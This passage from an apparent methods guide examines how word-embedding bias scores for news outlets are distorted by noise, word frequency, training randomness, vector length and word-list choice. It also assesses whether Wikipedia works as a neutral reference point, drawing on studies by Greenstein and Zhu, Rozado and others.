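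Shuffling may not remove every real difference. *A Wind of Change* (2019) suggests that words whose meaning has changed greatly still end up with slightly different mixtures of meanings in the two shuffled texts. If the outlet writes about "strikes" by workers and the reference about "strikes" by aircraft, each shuffled text will contain both, but seldom in exactly the same proportions. The baseline for such a word is then slightly too high, so subtracting it removes some real difference along with the noise.

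### Noise that reversed a political trend

Uncorrected noise can change the main conclusion of a study. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, measured partisanship in US Congress speeches from 1873 to 2016 by how well an observer could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Their measure uses phrase counts rather than word vectors, but it has the same weakness. There are so many possible phrases that members of one party will be the main users of many of them purely by chance.

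When the researchers assigned parties to speakers at random, the correct value was one half, the same as chance. The standard estimate was far from one half, and it rose and fell over the years much as the estimate for the real parties did. Taken at face value, the standard estimate implied that Congress had been much more partisan in the past than in recent years.

The corrected estimates gave the opposite history. The probability of identifying a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75 and 57% in 1989–90, then rose to 73% by 2007–09. One simple correction is to leave a speaker out of the data when deciding which party that speaker's phrases belong to. Dropping rare phrases was much less effective, and a significant error that varied over time remained even after the researchers excluded 99% of phrases.

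A ranking of news outlets could fail in the same way, because of differences in archive size rather than changes in the amount of speech. Shuffling the outlets' labels and recomputing the ranking would expose the error, because the outlets with small archives would still rank as the most distant.

### How word frequency moves signed scores

Random errors tend to cancel in a signed score, but word frequency can shift it systematically. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) made five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order. Each word kept its frequency but lost its original neighbours, so no word could have a genuine association with men or women. They scored every word by its average similarity to eight female words minus its average similarity to eight male words.

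With no bias, the scores should have centred on zero, but with skip-gram vectors the scores of common words leaned male, strongly so for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. This is probably because embeddings place common words near other common words. "He" occurs 11.8 million times in the researchers' Wikipedia text and "she" 3.5 million times, so a common word tends to be closer to "he" whatever it means.

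In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of "he" directly by deleting random sentences containing it until the word occurred about a million times, then 100,000 and then 10,000. The remaining sentences used "he" in the same way, so a good measure of bias should have given the same scores. With word2vec, the scores of the most common words moved towards "she" as "he" became rarer, while those of other words stayed roughly constant.

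The distortion was greatest with GloVe. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". The researchers found similar shifts on axes from "european" to "african" and from "poor" to "rich". Similarity also depended on word frequency in all 78 combinations of method and settings they tried on shuffled text.

The same distortion can affect political words. An outlet may mention the governing party far more often than the opposition, and this pattern can reverse after an election. A score that compares words by their similarity to "republicans" and "democrats" could then change even if the outlet describes both parties the same way as before.

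*Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-Black Bias across Regions* (Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) shows how convincing such an artefact can look. The researchers analysed 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they used WEAT to measure whether names typical of Black Americans were closer to unpleasant words than names typical of white Americans were. They compared these scores with other measures of racial attitudes and segregation in the same areas. The table gives the standardised coefficients, with statistically non-significant ones in brackets.

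| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Standard | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12 | 0.16 | (−0.09) | (−0.12) | (−0.12) |
| Relative frequency of Black names | (0.06) | (0.10) | (−0.05) | (−0.08) | (−0.12) |

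All five associations remained after the standard controls, which included poverty, education, population and region. In the last three columns, areas with more racial resentment seemed to have less biased tweets. This should have made readers suspicious, though many would have accepted the first two columns as proof that WEAT measures prejudice.

Van Loon and colleagues attribute this to word frequency. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so a rare name tends to lie closer to the negative words. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black Americans live, so WEAT gives these areas high scores for anti-Black bias whatever people there write. Once the researchers controlled for the relative frequency of Black names, none of the five associations was significant. The evidence for their explanation is strongest for implicit bias, where the coefficient fell from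 0.23 to 0.06. For segregation, the coefficient was −0.12, the same as with the standard controls, so name frequency may not fully explain that association.

### Remedies and what they leave behind

Cutting every outlet's text to the same length makes the amount of noise more similar across outlets, so a ranking is fairer. It doesn't remove the noise, however, and it adds noise for the large outlets that lose text. Outlets with equal amounts of text can also still use a given word different numbers of times. Van Loon and colleagues adapted a shared model with 500,000 tweets from each area, repeated this five times and averaged the results. They still found the artefact, because the names were still rarer in some areas than in others. To equalise the noise in the distance for "immigration", a researcher would have to sample the same number of uses of the word from each outlet.

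A split-half baseline measures the distance between two random halves of one outlet's text. It is easy to explain to readers, but it overstates the noise in the outlet's distance from a very large reference. In the example with 100 uses, each half has 50, so the expected squared distance between the halves is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. This is four times the noise in the distance from the reference, and subtracting it from 0.015 would give a negative result. For averaged vectors, one can divide the baseline by four. Trained spaces have no simple rule like this, so it is safer to compare half the outlet's text with an equally large sample of the reference, and then with the outlet's other half.

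The split should keep articles whole, because putting sentences from one article in both halves makes the halves too similar and the baseline too low. Even with a good split, the baseline misses systematic differences between the outlet and the reference, such as their topics, because both halves come from the same newsroom and cover the same events.

In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels "outlet" and "reference" among the articles many times and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in 9 of 999 shuffles, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.01. If the embedding spaces are trained separately, the researcher must retrain them for each shuffle, which takes a lot of computation. The result is also of limited interest, because a newspaper and an encyclopedia differ in so many ways that, with enough text, almost any newspaper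 would get a small p-value. A small p-value also doesn't make the inflated distance more accurate.

WEAT's own permutation test doesn't estimate how large the distance would be without bias, because it shuffles the chosen words, not the articles. It treats each word's similarities as exact, however few sentences they come from. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises the averaging that comes before the test because a mean doesn't reflect how much data it is based on. For example, 10 out of 20 and 2 out of 4 have the same mean, but the first is better evidence. In the paper's simulations with eight words per group, seemingly high effect sizes arose even when the underlying means were the same.

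Valentini, Sosa and colleagues suggest countering the frequency distortion by choosing opposed word lists with similar average frequencies. This is feasible for one text but much harder across 40 outlets, because a pair of words that is balanced in one may be badly unbalanced in another. Another option is to compute the score directly from co-occurrence counts. In the shuffled Wikipedias, a score based on PMI showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout. But PMI is noisy for rare words, and embeddings are used mainly to capture something it misses, the similarity between words that share neighbours without occurring together.

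Valentini, Sosa and colleagues also suggest copying documents at random until the opposed words are equally common, which they note is difficult with long word lists. Copying balances the frequencies without adding information. If an outlet uses a word 100 times and the researcher copies every use 100 times, the text contains 10,000 uses, but the noise in the squared distance is still 0.01. Calculating a standard error as if the copies were separate observations would give a noise estimate of 0.0001.

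## Does the score stay the same when the measurement is repeated?

The exact score usually changes, although rankings are often steadier. Two researchers who measure the same outlet can get different scores if they use different articles, word lists, vector lengths, scoring formulas or random numbers in training. Most of the evidence comes from scores for gender and other social biases, which use the same formulas as scores for political lean.

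### Random starts and missing articles

In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) separated the randomness of training from the effect of which documents a collection happens to contain. Their six collections included the New York Times's sports and music articles from 2000 and the opinions of two American appeals courts. For each collection and each of four embedding methods, they trained 50 models on the same documents in the same order, 50 on the same documents in random order, and 50 on bootstrap samples. Each bootstrap sample had as many documents as the original collection, drawn at random with repeats allowed, so it left out about 37% of the original documents and contained others more than once.

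They then picked 20 words per collection and measured how much each word's cosine similarities varied over the 50 runs. Changing the order of the documents made little difference, but the variation increased for all four methods when different documents were included.

Lists of nearest words can change completely between bootstrap runs. With skip-gram vectors trained on one court's opinions, the ten words closest to "pregnancy" in one run included "viability", "abortion" and "fetus". In another run they included "incarceration", "visit" and "birthday", and in a third "stepfather", "groin" and "jaw". The first and third lists had no words in common. Someone who trained only one space could have concluded that these judges associate pregnancy with abortion, or with prison, depending on the run. The opinions contain about 20 million words, more than twice the rough estimate above for an average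 news outlet.

Variation was greater when Antoniak and Mimno used only a fifth of a collection, and when they resampled whole documents instead of sentences. A long document can contain most of the uses of a rare word, so including or omitting that document can change the word's vector a great deal. If half of a newspaper's uses of "fracking" come from one investigative series, the word's vector will depend heavily on whether the crawler found that series.

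Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging similarities over several bootstrap samples, and found that about 20 were enough. A quicker check is to train on the same text a few times and count how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours stay the same. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) defines stability this way and reports that ten neighbours work about as well as a hundred.

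### The length of the vectors

The researcher also has to choose how many numbers each vector contains. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, tested how this choice affects a common gender-bias score, the average size of the cosine between a set of words W and a gender axis g:

score = (1/|W|) Σ |cos(w, g)|, summed over the words w in W

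Earlier researchers reported a score of 0.08 for occupation words in vectors trained on Google News, and concluded that the vectors were biased. Mirzaev and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors of several lengths on the same 23,000 Wikipedia articles. As the vectors got longer, the score fell towards zero. In many cases the score changed more with the settings, especially vector length, than with the choice of text.

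They attribute the decline to the geometry of cosine similarity, since even arbitrary pairs of words become less similar as vectors gain dimensions. For random directions in d dimensions, the average size of the cosine is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.11 for 50 dimensions and 0.05 for 300. A researcher could therefore appear to halve an outlet's bias just by using vectors with more dimensions. The Google News vectors have 300 dimensions, so the reported 0.08 is less striking when compared with the 0.05 expected from random directions.

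The ranking of the occupation words was more stable than their scores. Spaces with at least 128 numbers per vector gave similar rankings of which occupations leaned most towards one gender, but shorter vectors gave unstable ones. The ranking of whole texts was usually stable too, although whether Twitter or Wikipedia scored as more biased depended on vector length. Researchers therefore need to use the same length for every outlet, and a careful researcher would also check whether the ranking changes at another length.

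### The words on the lists

Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected the word lists used in earlier studies of bias and recorded each list's source and the reason for choosing it. They found that researchers had little guidance for choosing such words and often reused lists made for a different context. Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, report that the collection included 178 pairs of gendered words and that the choice of pairs could greatly change the result.

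News outlets with different politics may use different words for the same people. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* gives the example of liberal outlets that write "immigrant" where conservative ones may write "alien". A word list that contains only "immigrant" would miss some of the conservative outlets' coverage, probably including the most hostile part.

Researchers can estimate the effect of word choice by treating their list as a sample of all the words they could reasonably have chosen. Mirzaev and colleagues drew new lists at random from the words on the original ones, again allowing repeats, and recalculated the bias scores of several Reddit forums. The politics forum scored higher than the pictures forum, but the difference was well within the variation caused by word choice (p > 0.5). The difference between the programming forum and the lower-scoring politics forum was much clearer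 (p < 0.001). Studies that rank outlets should include this test, since it requires no new training.

### Reliability tests from psychology

Du and colleagues tested the consistency of gender-bias scores with methods psychologists use for questionnaires. They used 23 pairs of gendered words and text from two Reddit forums and Wikipedia. They trained skip-gram and GloVe 32 times on each text, changing only the random seed.

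Du and colleagues first tested test-retest reliability, or whether the scores stay the same from one training run to the next. For each word they calculated an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in its scores that comes from the choice of gender pair and not from the training run. If the pairs contribute a variance of 0.03 and the runs 0.01, the correlation is 0.03/0.04 = 0.75. Most words scored above 0.6, which they consider acceptable. With skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, about 0.01% of 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary.

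This result is more reassuring than the changing neighbours of "pregnancy", but the two are compatible. Du and colleagues kept the documents the same, and each of their Reddit forums had more than 130 million words. With that much text, changing only the random start seems to be a minor problem. Missing documents can be a serious problem in a smaller corpus.

The second test treated three scoring formulas as if they were three human raters. One was the difference between a word's cosines with the male and female words, and another was the relational inner product described earlier. The third looked at the word's 100 nearest neighbours:

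score = (neighbours that lean male − neighbours that lean female) / 100

For most words, the intraclass correlation between the formulas was low, which means the formulas differed in how a single word's score varied across the gender pairs. Comparisons between different words were much more consistent. Their scores correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92 from one formula to another, so largely the same words leaned male whichever formula was used.

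The third test asked whether the words on one list, such as eight words about science, behave alike. Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which for t words is

α = [t/(t − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the words' variances) / (variance of their total)]

Suppose a researcher scores "refugee" and "migrant" across many outlets, and each word's scores have a variance of 1. If the scores are unrelated, their total has a variance of 2 and α = 2 × (1 − 2/2) = 0. If their covariance is 0.5, the total has a variance of 3 and α = 2 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.67. Du and colleagues found high consistency within most of their lists. For news, high consistency would be good but limited evidence, because the scores for "refugee" and "migrant" could also move together when an outlet reports more on border crossings.

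### Four embedding methods on the same news

*No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, by Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth, is the most relevant test for news. They grouped the 47 outlets mentioned earlier, with 520,798 articles from 2010 to 2021, as liberal (19), neutral (10) or conservative (18) according to ratings from the website AllSides. They then trained vectors on each group's articles with four methods:

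- Word2vec.
- A frequency-agnostic method, in which one network learns the vectors while a second tries to tell from them which words are rare. The first learns to make this impossible.
- Fine-tuned BERT, which they trained further on the articles and then gave single words without any context.
- Decontextualized BERT, which computes a vector for every occurrence of a word in the articles and averages them.

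They first checked whether the vectors captured ordinary meaning, by comparing cosine similarities with human judgements of how similar two words are. On two standard tests, the correlations were practically zero for word2vec (−0.03 to 0.07), compared with 0.46 to 0.57 for the frequency-agnostic method, 0.25 to 0.48 for fine-tuned BERT and 0.62 to 0.77 for decontextualized BERT.

The shortage of text that Spliethöver and colleagues suggest can't fully explain word2vec's failure. At 800 words an article, the liberal group alone had about 230 million words, while the HuffPost vectors discussed earlier were trained on 68 million and still solved half of a standard set of analogies. A fault in the training or processing seems at least as likely, so we can't conclude that word2vec always fails on news. The results are still a good reason for researchers to run such a check before they interpret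 any bias score.

Spliethöver and colleagues next used WEAT to measure bias about gender, ethnicity and religion. Drawing on research in psychology, they expected conservative outlets to show more bias than liberal ones against women, African Americans and Islam, with neutral outlets in between. Positive scores in the table mean bias against these groups. One sentence in the paper gives the opposite signs, but the paper's measure of accuracy, the conservative score minus the liberal one, makes sense only with the signs used here.

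| Bias | Method | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative | Conservative minus liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Word2vec | −0.151 | −0.169 | 0.230 | 0.381 |
| | Frequency-agnostic | 0.632 | 0.611 | 0.763 | 0.131 |
| | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.275 | 0.036 | 0.671 | 0.396 |
| | Decontextualized BERT | 0.334 | 0.409 | 0.370 | 0.036 |
| Ethnicity | Word2vec | 0.060 | −0.061 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| | Frequency-agnostic | 0.555 | 0.680 | 0.658 | 0.103 |
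| | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.419 | −0.182 |
| | Decontextualized BERT | 0.419 | 0.422 | 0.429 | 0.010 |
| Religion | Word2vec | 0.301 | −0.002 | −0.298 | −0.600 |
| | Frequency-agnostic | 1.166 | 0.795 | 1.181 | 0.015 |
| | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.873 | 1.235 | 0.442 | −0.431 |
| | Decontextualized BERT | 0.479 | 0.486 | 0.519 | 0.040 |

Conservative outlets scored higher than liberal ones in nine of the twelve comparisons, as expected, but several of these differences are tiny on a scale from −2 to 2. The largest difference was for religion with word2vec, where liberal outlets scored higher. All three groups were in the expected order in only two of the twelve comparisons, which is how many would be on average if the order were random.

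The choice of method affected the score more than the outlets' politics did. Conservative outlets' scores for religion ranged from −0.298 to 1.181 across the four methods, so the same articles looked either slightly biased against Christianity or strongly biased against Islam. On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same text differed by 0.84, while liberal and conservative outlets differed by 0.20 under the same method. The range of four scores is naturally wider than the difference between two, but this accounts for only about half of the fourfold gap.

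A score can also be very stable because it hardly depends on the outlet. Decontextualized BERT did best on the similarity tests but gave the three groups almost the same scores, such as 0.419, 0.422 and 0.429 for ethnicity. The outlets may be that similar, or the scores may mostly reflect the large amount of other text BERT had already learned from.

### When the vectors crowd in one direction

Cosine similarity works best when the vectors in a space vary about equally in every direction. They often crowd in one direction instead, a property called anisotropy. Ono and colleagues found that random pairs of vectors had an average cosine of 0.997 in GPT-2, 0.821 in BERT and 0.059 in word2vec.

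Suppose "welcome" is at (12, 0.5) and "unwelcome" at (12, −0.5), where the second coordinate represents attitude. Their cosine similarity is 0.997, because the large first coordinate outweighs the difference in attitude. If the average of all vectors in the space is (10, 0), subtracting it gives (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), whose cosine is 0.88. The first coordinate still dominates because it varies more. If the standard deviations of the two coordinates are 2 and 0.5, dividing the centered coordinates by them gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0.

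Whitening, the rescaling mentioned earlier, does this in every direction at once:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. Several transformations can make the variation equal, and Ono and colleagues chose the one that moves the vectors least. They estimated μ and Σ for each model from up to 100,000 samples drawn from Wikipedia text or, for word2vec and GloVe, from the vocabulary.

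Whitening changed the significance of 22 of the 70 WEAT results (31%). Twelve associations lost significance and ten became significant. Eight of the twelve that lost it concerned European-American and African-American names. Some of the new results look like clear corrections. For example, before whitening, GPT-2's vectors placed weapons closer than musical instruments to pleasant words, with an effect size of −0.87. Afterwards the effect size was +1.05, which matches how people generally feel about the two.

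Of the 70 results, 29 either changed significance or shifted by more than 0.5 in effect size, so the problem isn't limited to borderline cases, such as a p-value moving from 0.04 to 0.06. Whitening could also amplify noise in news embeddings, because it enlarges the directions in which the vectors vary least. In a space trained on one outlet's limited text, those directions may be mostly noise. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting scores both with and without whitening, but they didn't test how the results depend on the text used to estimate it.

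### How to report the uncertainty

According to *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022), no standard exists for the evidence needed to trust a bias measure. A reasonable minimum is an interval around each score and a statement of what the interval covers.

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, by Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, uses all the individual distances between words to avoid the averaging problem described earlier. For each word of interest, such as "muslim", the model estimates four average distances: to stereotypes about that group, to stereotypes about other groups, to neutral words about people, and to unrelated words.

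The model is hierarchical, so it also estimates how much these averages vary from word to word, and pulls poorly measured words towards the overall average. Suppose a word's average distance from four attribute words is 0.70, the overall average is 0.90, and the standard deviation is 0.1 both within and between words. The four observations together get four times the weight of the overall average, so the estimate is (4 × 0.70 + 0.90)/5 = 0.74. The paper reports 89% intervals, which in this example would run from about 0.67 to 0.81. Given the model, the true average has an 89% chance of being in that range.

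Most of the intervals in the paper were wide, largely because the word lists were short. The interpretation also depended on the comparison groups. In vectors trained on Reddit, gendered words were about 0.6 from the stereotypes of both their own and the opposite gender, and about 0.9 from the neutral words. Comparing only the stereotypes of their own gender with the neutral words would look like strong bias. Similarly, if "immigrants" is close to hostile words in an outlet's embedding space, a researcher should check whether it is just as close to sympathetic ones.

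These intervals treat the vectors as exact, so they leave out the uncertainty caused by limited text. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) estimates part of that uncertainty for GloVe. GloVe fits vectors so that their dot products, after adding constants, match the logarithms of how often words occur together. If the vectors of the words that occur near a given word are held fixed, finding that word's vector is a weighted regression with one observation per nearby word. The regression gives standard errors, which are larger for rare words.

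Vallebueno and colleagues calculated standard errors for word embeddings trained on twentieth-century American texts. They couldn't statistically separate the three health occupations closest to "doctor". A measure of bias against Asian surnames showed no significant trend over the decades. It was higher when they used only the most frequent surnames, probably because these included names of historical figures such as Mao. Researchers often drop rare names because their vectors are unreliable. With standard errors, they can keep those names and use a more representative list.

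The method works only for words that have more distinct neighbours than the vectors have dimensions. In a collection of New York Times articles, it covered 96% of words when the vectors had 50 dimensions, but only 36% when they had 300.

| Method | What it varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of documents | Articles and random starts | Word lists and settings |
| Bootstrap of word lists | Chosen words | Vectors |
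| Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's model | Distances between the chosen words | Vectors |
| Vallebueno and colleagues' standard errors | Word's position, given its counts | Articles, neighbours' vectors and settings |

A researcher who wants to describe one particular archive can hold the articles fixed when computing the interval. But outlet bias is a lasting tendency, and the archive is only a sample of what the outlet tends to publish, so bootstrapping the articles is a better basis for judging the outlet. If each run also resamples the word lists, the interval will include uncertainty from both the articles and the word lists. Twenty runs may be enough for a stable average, but estimating the ends of a 95% interval takes hundreds.

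### Stable rankings and stable values

A measure can rank outlets consistently even if its values mean little on their own. In this invented example, a researcher scores three outlets twice, using word vectors of a different length each time.

| Outlet | Score with 50 numbers | Score with 300 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The ranking is the same in both columns. But a rule that labels every outlet above 0.15 as biased would label A and B as biased in the first column and none in the second. A fixed threshold therefore makes sense only for one exact set of texts, settings and word lists, and scores from studies that used different ones can't be compared.

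Rankings also need intervals. If two outlets average 0.31 and 0.30 over many bootstrap runs, and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the first outlet will rank higher in only about 64% of runs, so it is better to call them tied. If the second outlet averaged 0.21 instead, the order would almost never change. For a list of 40 outlets, a range of plausible ranks for each is more informative than a single rank.

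A ranking can stay the same across repeated runs and still be wrong. If a small archive inflates an outlet's distance, as described earlier, it does so in every run, so the outlet can keep the same incorrect rank.

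## Is Wikipedia neutral enough to be the zero point?

Wikipedia is neutral enough to serve as a common point of comparison, but not neutral enough to show which outlets are unbiased. Studies have mostly found that its articles on American politics lean mildly left, and its neutrality policy allows such a lean if reliable sources share it. Even a balanced Wikipedia would be an imperfect zero point, because it is an encyclopedia rather than a newspaper and relies on many of the outlets that researchers want to measure.

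### The case for Wikipedia

English Wikipedia is one of the few large collections of text with an explicit neutrality rule. According to *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026), this rule was the first policy its editors wrote, in February 2001, a month after the site launched. Many people also check the text. In a sample of articles on American politics from 2012, the average article had 839 contributors and 1,924 revisions.

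Wikipedia is also large enough to train good word vectors. For *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, Rozado (2024) extracted 23.6 gigabytes of article text from an October 2022 copy. His word2vec vectors solved 76% of a standard set of analogies, far more than the HuffPost and Breitbart vectors described earlier.

Wikipedia keeps a public record of its corrections. Editors can tag an article as biased, and the tag stays in the article's history after someone removes it. However, removing a tag doesn't always mean that the bias was corrected. Aleksandrova, Lareau and Ménard (2019), in *Multilingual Sentence-Level Bias Detection in Wikipedia*, found 197,953 tag removals in the English histories. In 31% of them, the editor deleted the tag and changed nothing else, which the researchers attribute to feuds between editors. After filtering out such cases, they had people read a sample of the sentences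 that editors had removed, and the readers judged only about half of them biased. Some edits replaced one slant with another, as when an editor changed a description of the South Korean politician Kim Dae-jung from "leftist" to "progressive".

### What the policy requires

*Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* quotes English Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which requires editors to represent all the significant views published by reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". The requirement of proportion matters most for a zero point, because if most reliable sources criticise a tax reform, an article that follows the policy will be mostly critical too.

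Suppose three-quarters of the reliable sources on a subject have a lean of −0.2, where negative means left, and the other quarter have a lean of +0.2. An article that weights them correctly has a lean of

0.75 × (−0.2) + 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.1

An outlet with no lean appears to lean right by 0.1 when it is compared with this article. The article is therefore an off-centre zero point, even though no editor has broken Wikipedia's neutrality policy.

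*Recommended Practices*, most of whose authors work for the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia's host, describes Wikipedia's neutrality policy as requiring impartial summaries rather than impartial content. According to the paper, a faithful summary can be quite positive or quite negative in tone. Editors may also use biased sources if their facts are reliable. Calling someone a dictator can be a slur in one article and an accurate summary of the sources in another.

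Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger, now one of its critics, points to a different policy in his own draft from January 2002, under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". In the example above, an article that gave both sides equal space would have a lean of zero. But the same rule would require an even-handed article about whether the Earth is flat. Neither rule is obviously right for measuring newspapers, and a researcher who chooses Wikipedia has, perhaps without noticing, chosen proportional coverage over equal coverage.

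Recent changes to the neutrality policy matter little for studies of English-language news. The common standard proposed in June 2026 is meant for smaller Wikipedias, and Risker writes that English Wikipedia already meets it. The changes matter more for studies in other languages. *Recommended Practices* counts 126 language editions with a formal neutrality policy, out of more than 300, and editors enforce it differently across editions. Distances from Bulgarian Wikipedia and English Wikipedia therefore have different zero points.

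The Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (2025) objects to the Wikimedia Foundation advising researchers on how to study its own site, and mocks the assumption that there is only one way to reflect a controversy. The second objection matters for using Wikipedia as the zero point, because two editors can both follow its neutrality policy and still weigh the sources differently.

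### Democratic and Republican phrases

The longest series of measurements comes from the economists Greenstein and Zhu. Their 2012 paper, *Collective Intelligence and Neutral Point of View*, scored 70,668 Wikipedia articles on American politics with a method that Gentzkow and Shapiro had developed for newspapers. The method uses 1,000 phrases that one party's members of Congress used more than the other's in 2005. For example, "civil rights" and "trade deficit" count as Democratic, and "illegal immigration" and "border security" as Republican. A negative score means a Democratic slant, and an article with none of the phrases scores zero.

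Only 28,382 of the articles, or 40%, contained any of the phrases, and 41% of those contained just one. Their average slant in January 2011 was −0.09. The yearly average moved towards zero, from −0.53 in 2002, when there were few articles, to −0.18 in 2003 and −0.07 in 2010. When Greenstein and Zhu gave more weight to articles with more revisions, the average in the later years was about −0.05.

Whether a slant of −0.07 is small depends on the comparison. Greenstein and Zhu describe the recent articles as close to the middle, but they also say this slant is equivalent to that of strongly Democratic newspapers such as the San Francisco Chronicle and the Baltimore Sun. Newspapers differ so little on this scale that a small error in the zero point can move a newspaper from one side to the other.

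Wikipedia's slant also varies by subject. Articles on civil rights averaged −0.16, those on trade +0.06, and those on abortion about zero. An outlet with a slant of −0.05 on every subject would be 0.11 to the right of Wikipedia on civil rights and 0.11 to the left of it on trade. Its overall score would depend on how much it wrote about each subject.

Editing reversed the slant of only 9% of the 12,902 articles that contained listed phrases in both their first and last versions. Greenstein and Zhu (2012), in *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, attribute most of the reduction in slant to new articles with the opposite slant. This kind of balance is of limited use for word embeddings. A slanted article about unions and an oppositely slanted one about gun owners cancel out in an average over articles, but not in the vector for "union", which depends mostly on the articles that use the word.

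Greenstein and Zhu (2018), in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?*, compared Wikipedia with the expert-written Encyclopædia Britannica. Because some subjects attract more partisan phrases than others, they matched 3,918 pairs of articles on the same subjects. Both encyclopedias had a Democratic slant on average. Wikipedia's was slightly stronger, although the difference was statistically significant in only 4 of 23 categories. Of those four, Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration.

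Much of the difference came from length. Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words and Britannica's 1,778, so Wikipedia's had more room for partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly closer to neutral than Britannica. The per-word comparison is more relevant here because word2vec is trained on running text, without regard to article boundaries. Doubling the number of revisions reduced an article's bias by about 0.01, while doubling its length increased it by about 0.02.

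Hube (2017), in *Bias in Wikipedia*, fairly doubts that an old list of phrases is still a sound basis for measuring political bias, since party vocabulary changes quickly. Another problem is that some phrases have no alternative. An article about Saddam Hussein has to name him, whatever its politics. Greenstein and Zhu (2018) addressed this by repeating the analysis with only the 638 phrases for which a copy editor could find a substitute, and the results held.

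A deeper problem is that this method also has a zero point, the midpoint between the vocabularies of two American parties in 2005. There is no particular reason why an encyclopedia with readers and editors all over the world should fall there. The studies show only that Wikipedia and the middle of Congress were slightly different zero points.

### Sentiment towards public figures

Rozado's report, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, uses more recent text and a different method. He took 1,628 political terms, mostly names of people and organisations, from existing lists instead of choosing them himself. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo then labelled up to 200 Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning each term as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) towards the person or organisation, which gave about 175,000 labels.

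On average, the labels were more positive for the left than for the right among recent US presidents, Supreme Court justices, senators, representatives, governors, journalists and news organisations, and among prime ministers of Western countries. Rozado calls the tendency mild to moderate. He found no meaningful difference for British members of parliament or for American think tanks. The British result is informative because MPs were by far the largest group from outside the United States. If Wikipedia's editors wrote more warmly about the left in general, Labour politicians should have benefited too. Rozado suggests that British politics may be less polarised, and that some MPs share their names with people outside politics, which would make a difference harder to detect.

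The Signpost took the report seriously but questioned how to interpret it. The main problem is that sentiment scores reflect both what happened and how the article describes it, so real scandals can look like bias, as with the television channels described earlier. *Recommended Practices* advises against sentiment analysis for this reason, except with closely matched texts, such as an article and the sources it cites.

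Rozado considers a related objection, that conservatives might express more negative emotion, which Wikipedia reports. He replies that research on this is divided and that he told the model to label the attitude towards the person, not the person's own statements. This reasonably answers that objection, but it doesn't address scandals.

The choice of gpt-3.5-turbo as the labeller is another weakness. Rozado found that OpenAI's word embeddings associate political names with positive and negative words in a way that partly matches the pattern in Wikipedia. If gpt-3.5-turbo had learned similar associations, it might have labelled the same paragraph more negatively when it was about a Republican. Swapping the names in a sample of paragraphs would have tested this.

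In the most relevant part of the report, which doesn't depend on the labeller, Rozado trained word2vec on all of Wikipedia and measured how close left-leaning and right-leaning names were to 878 positive and 878 negative words. In most categories, left-leaning names were closer to the positive words and right-leaning names to the negative ones. This is nearly the same calculation used for the axis scores described earlier, applied to the reference corpus itself. An outlet that placed both parties' names equally close to the positive words would therefore seem to favour Republicans when compared with Wikipedia.

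This result would be the same whether Wikipedia's associations reflect real events or its editors' politics, because the word vectors would be identical. In the first case, Wikipedia is a good zero point and an outlet that lacks those associations may be playing down one side's scandals, but in the second, that outlet may be the neutral one.

Removing biased passages from Wikipedia before training requires a person or a model to identify them. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues) tested whether language models could recognise edits that broke Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The models were right only 64% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50%. Newer models may do better, but most were trained on Wikipedia, so they aren't independent judges of it.

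### The genre gap

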